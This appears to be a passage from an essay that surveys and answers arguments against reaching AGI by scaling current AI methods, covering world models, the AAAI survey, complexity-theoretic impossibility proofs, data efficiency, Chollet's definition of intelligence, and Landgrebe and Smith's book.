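If e is 1% and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 1 in 23,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice their errors and correct them. Claude Opus 4.6 managed half of the tasks that take people twelve hours, which it could hardly have done if every error were final.

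LeCun's stronger argument is that an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict the results of its actions, and that language models don't have one. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) interprets this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could represent a world model, but it is an open question whether it can learn one from text. Supporters of scaling reply that predicting text well already requires some knowledge of how the world works, and that developers also train models on images, video and practice tasks. Guerzhoy finds that many seemingly different sceptical arguments rest on the same doubt about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data.

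Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he drew attention to "The Illusion of Thinking", an Apple study that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models could solve it with a few discs but failed completely at around ten, which takes 1,023 moves, even when the researchers told them the procedure. Critics of the study replied that the models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs. That reply arguably supports Marcus, since such a program consists of explicit symbols and rules. If code interpreters and similar tools explain much of the progress of 2026, as he suspects, that progress is also evidence for the combination he recommends.

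The best reply to Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus is that training sometimes produces an ability that nobody designed. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it is hard to know in advance which ideas people will have to invent. But training produces such abilities only when they help with the training task. Continued progress doesn't settle the argument, because new methods have contributed to that progress about as much as larger training runs have.

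### What the AAAI survey asked

Many researchers share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey of 475 people alongside a panel's report on the future of the field. Landymore reported in *Futurism* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

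The question covered every current approach, although news reports often describe the result as a judgment on language models. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 from enormous computers and one new idea should have answered "unlikely", as should someone who thought AGI was centuries away. The result is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers think scaling is insufficient, but weak evidence of how much they think computing power matters.

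The answers also predate much of the recent progress. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel of 24 researchers identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and reasoning about causes. Planning has probably improved the most since then, if METR's time horizons are a fair guide.

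### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something much stronger than a shortage of ideas. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so unlike Penrose they believe that a suitable program exists. But they argue that finding it is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up.

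They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of what people do in different situations. The engineer has a limit K on the length of the program and a way of drawing samples from D, a distribution of situations paired with human behaviours. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
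- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like.
- ε(n) is a margin above chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

For example, if ten out of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The other assumptions are equally generous. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

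The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could use it as follows:

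1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give samples of them to the method.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will fail in a vast number of situations.

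The mistake is in step 1. Hirahara's strings and labels need not resemble anything people do, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on them. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D refers to human behaviour in the informal argument but can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the situations were photographs, the same reasoning would show that nobody could learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, although AlexNet succeeded at this, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

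The theorem's very low pass mark also counts against its conclusion. If the behaviours are typed replies, most possible strings of characters are gibberish, so an easily written program that answers "I don't know" to everything will give a human-like reply far more often than chance. Human behaviour is therefore easy to learn to the theorem's standard, so the theorem must be about something else.

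Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including one that scrambles a message using a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the scrambled message without the key. Guerzhoy replies that hiding the key makes this an unnatural learning problem. Another person couldn't predict the message either, so failing to predict it wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than a human. He claims only that nobody has proved that AGI is unlearnable, not that he has proved it is learnable.

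In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds that a physical process has already produced creatures with human abilities. If producing them were intractable, their existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. Patricia Rich, van Rooij and colleagues had argued in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that crediting evolution with the mind's efficient design only moves the difficulty to evolution, which would have had to find that design. Since we exist, either evolution could find it in a feasible time or we were extremely lucky. It would be strange for a critic to have to rely on luck, though the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described makes it hard to rule out.

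### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

Ramez Naam has used computational complexity to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Most interesting problems become much harder as they get larger, so he expects each increase in intelligence to bring a smaller improvement than the last. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, answers arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

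He mainly argues that complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and for 1,904,711 cities they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can also change a problem to make it easier, as a warehouse owner does by painting lines on the floor for robots to follow.

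Complexity theory also ignores differences in speed between machines. Two machines may face the same steep rise in difficulty, but one that runs a million times faster will still solve larger problems. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that these limits might apply to brains as well as computers. They can't be a reason to think that a computer will fall short of a brain.

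One of Naam's examples now supports Gwern. Predicting how an arbitrary protein folds is intractable in the worst case, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins very accurately after training on roughly 170,000 known structures. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not arbitrary.

Gwern's answer removes a supposed barrier but doesn't show that any particular method will succeed. Researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab, who study which functions a network can learn, argue that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into layers of small steps, each depending on only a few inputs, much like the layers of a deep network. This can't fully explain what networks can learn, because encryption methods break down in the same way and nobody can learn them from examples. The lab therefore also requires that simple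 parts of the function reveal something about the whole and that small changes to the input don't change the output much. It describes this condition as more conjectural than the argument about layers. Much of human behaviour seems to meet the condition, but nobody has proved that enough of it does.

### Learning from little data

Even if a machine can learn human behaviour, current methods may need far too many examples. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. LeCun often mentions that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies have trained self-driving cars on millions of hours of driving.

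Children do receive a lot of information that isn't language. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that AI should learn from video, but his figure also weakens the claim that children learn from very little. The gap remains, though, because children who are born blind also grow up intelligent. Evolution may have given children a head start, but the genome is too small to store much knowledge. It could more easily hold a better learning rule, which would be the kind of missing idea McCarthy had in mind.

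François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made this kind of efficiency the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". In simplified form, he proposed that

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

On Chollet's definition, a program that needs ten times as much practice to become twice as good has become less intelligent. Developers can therefore improve a system's skill with more training data without making it more intelligent. But the formula doesn't include the amount of computation, so a machine that learned more from the same few examples by processing them for longer would score higher. The definition counts against using computing power to train on more data, but not against using it to learn more from the same data.

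In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that language models rely on memory. When a famous puzzle is reworded so that the usual answer is wrong, the models still tend to give it. Companies then correct these failures one at a time, with the help of more than 25,000 full-time workers, but small changes to the corrected puzzles can still cause mistakes.

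The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best answer so far. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles private, so companies can't correct a model's mistakes on individual puzzles. The steep rise in scores during 2026 is therefore strong evidence that models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because experience in his formula includes everything a model learned in training, and developers may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

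Rich Sutton's criticism is more surprising, because many people treat his "Bitter Lesson" as the case for scaling language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he objected to what the computing power is used for, arguing that these models learn to imitate what people say rather than to predict what will happen in the world when they act. He said they have no real goal, so nothing determines which response is right, and they don't learn from experience while people use them. Sutton thought that understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which he would count as another example of the Bitter Lesson.

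Reinforcement learning already addresses part of this complaint. When a model practises on a programming problem, it has a goal, and running the program shows whether it has succeeded. Learning during use remains a weakness, because a typical model's parameters stay fixed after training and it can remember a job only through its notes and the text in its context window. Good notes can help a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score with better memory management suggests. But the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are short, while an employee may spend months learning a job.

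### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, think that no new learning method could succeed. The argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate the human mind or something equally capable on a computer.
2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that describes its behaviour accurately enough.
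3. The brain is a complex system. Its parts and their interactions keep changing, it depends on a constant supply of energy, and its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour.
4. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible, however fast computers become. One of their reasons is that machine learning depends on representative samples, in which past cases resemble future ones. A conversation can depend on a remark that nobody has made before, and they argue that no collection of old conversations can prepare a machine for it.

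One problem with this argument is that producing realistic behaviour is much easier than predicting what a particular system will do. A weather model that runs for three simulated months will produce realistic storms, even though nobody can forecast the weather in London three months from now. Similarly, an artificial mind would have to respond sensibly to a new remark, but it wouldn't have to give the same reply as a particular person.

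AI also doesn't need to model a brain. Chess programs beat grandmasters without emulating their brains. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess has fixed rules, while a general intelligence must deal with markets, politics and other people, which are themselves complex systems. But people deal with all of these without an adequate mathematical model of any of them, so intelligence can't require such a model.

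The book, which appeared a few months before ChatGPT, used conversation as one of its main examples of something machines would never master. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a human and a machine and decide which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. GPT-4.5 did far better than the book gave readers reason to expect, although five minutes is too short to test general intelligence.

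### What would prove the critics wrong?

Sutskever and Sutton deny that computing power is sufficient, but both expect to use a great deal of it. Other critics think it hardly matters. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, describes a man who buys tomatoes for two dollars a pound and sells them for one, and whose accountant tells him he needs a bigger truck. Marks argues that a faster computer would help AI no more than a bigger truck would help this man. Turing's machine of the 1930s could in principle have done anything that today's computers do, so Marks doesn't expect greater speed to produce new ideas.

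The story works only if the business loses money on every pound. If each pound brought a profit, a bigger truck would be a good investment. Computing power seems closer to the profitable case, since larger training runs have usually produced better models. What a machine can do in principle also matters less than Marks suggests. A PDP-10 with enough memory could run GPT-3, but it would take about four days to produce each token.

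The table shows which objections would still hold if somebody built an AGI, in each of two cases. In the first, developers succeed just by scaling up the methods of 2026. In the second, they use very large computers but also need important new methods.

| Objection | Scaling alone succeeds | Scaling and new methods succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Important ideas are missing (LeCun, Sutskever, Marcus, Sutton) | refuted | confirmed |
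| Learning human behaviour is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | refuted | refuted if the system learned from human data |
| No computer can reproduce a mind (Landgrebe and Smith, Penrose) | refuted | refuted |
| Faster computers add nothing new (Marks) | refuted | refuted if the methods needed the speed |

McCarthy's position is the hardest to refute. He said only that existing ideas were not guaranteed to be enough, which would have been true even if they had turned out to be enough. Neither outcome would refute his belief that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, because an AGI on a huge computer wouldn't show that a smaller computer couldn't run one.

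The two cases are also hard to tell apart. Developers created reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning, an old method, to language models on a much larger scale. A supporter of scaling can call that further scaling, while Sutskever can call it research. Unless they agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea, both could claim that AGI's arrival proved them right.
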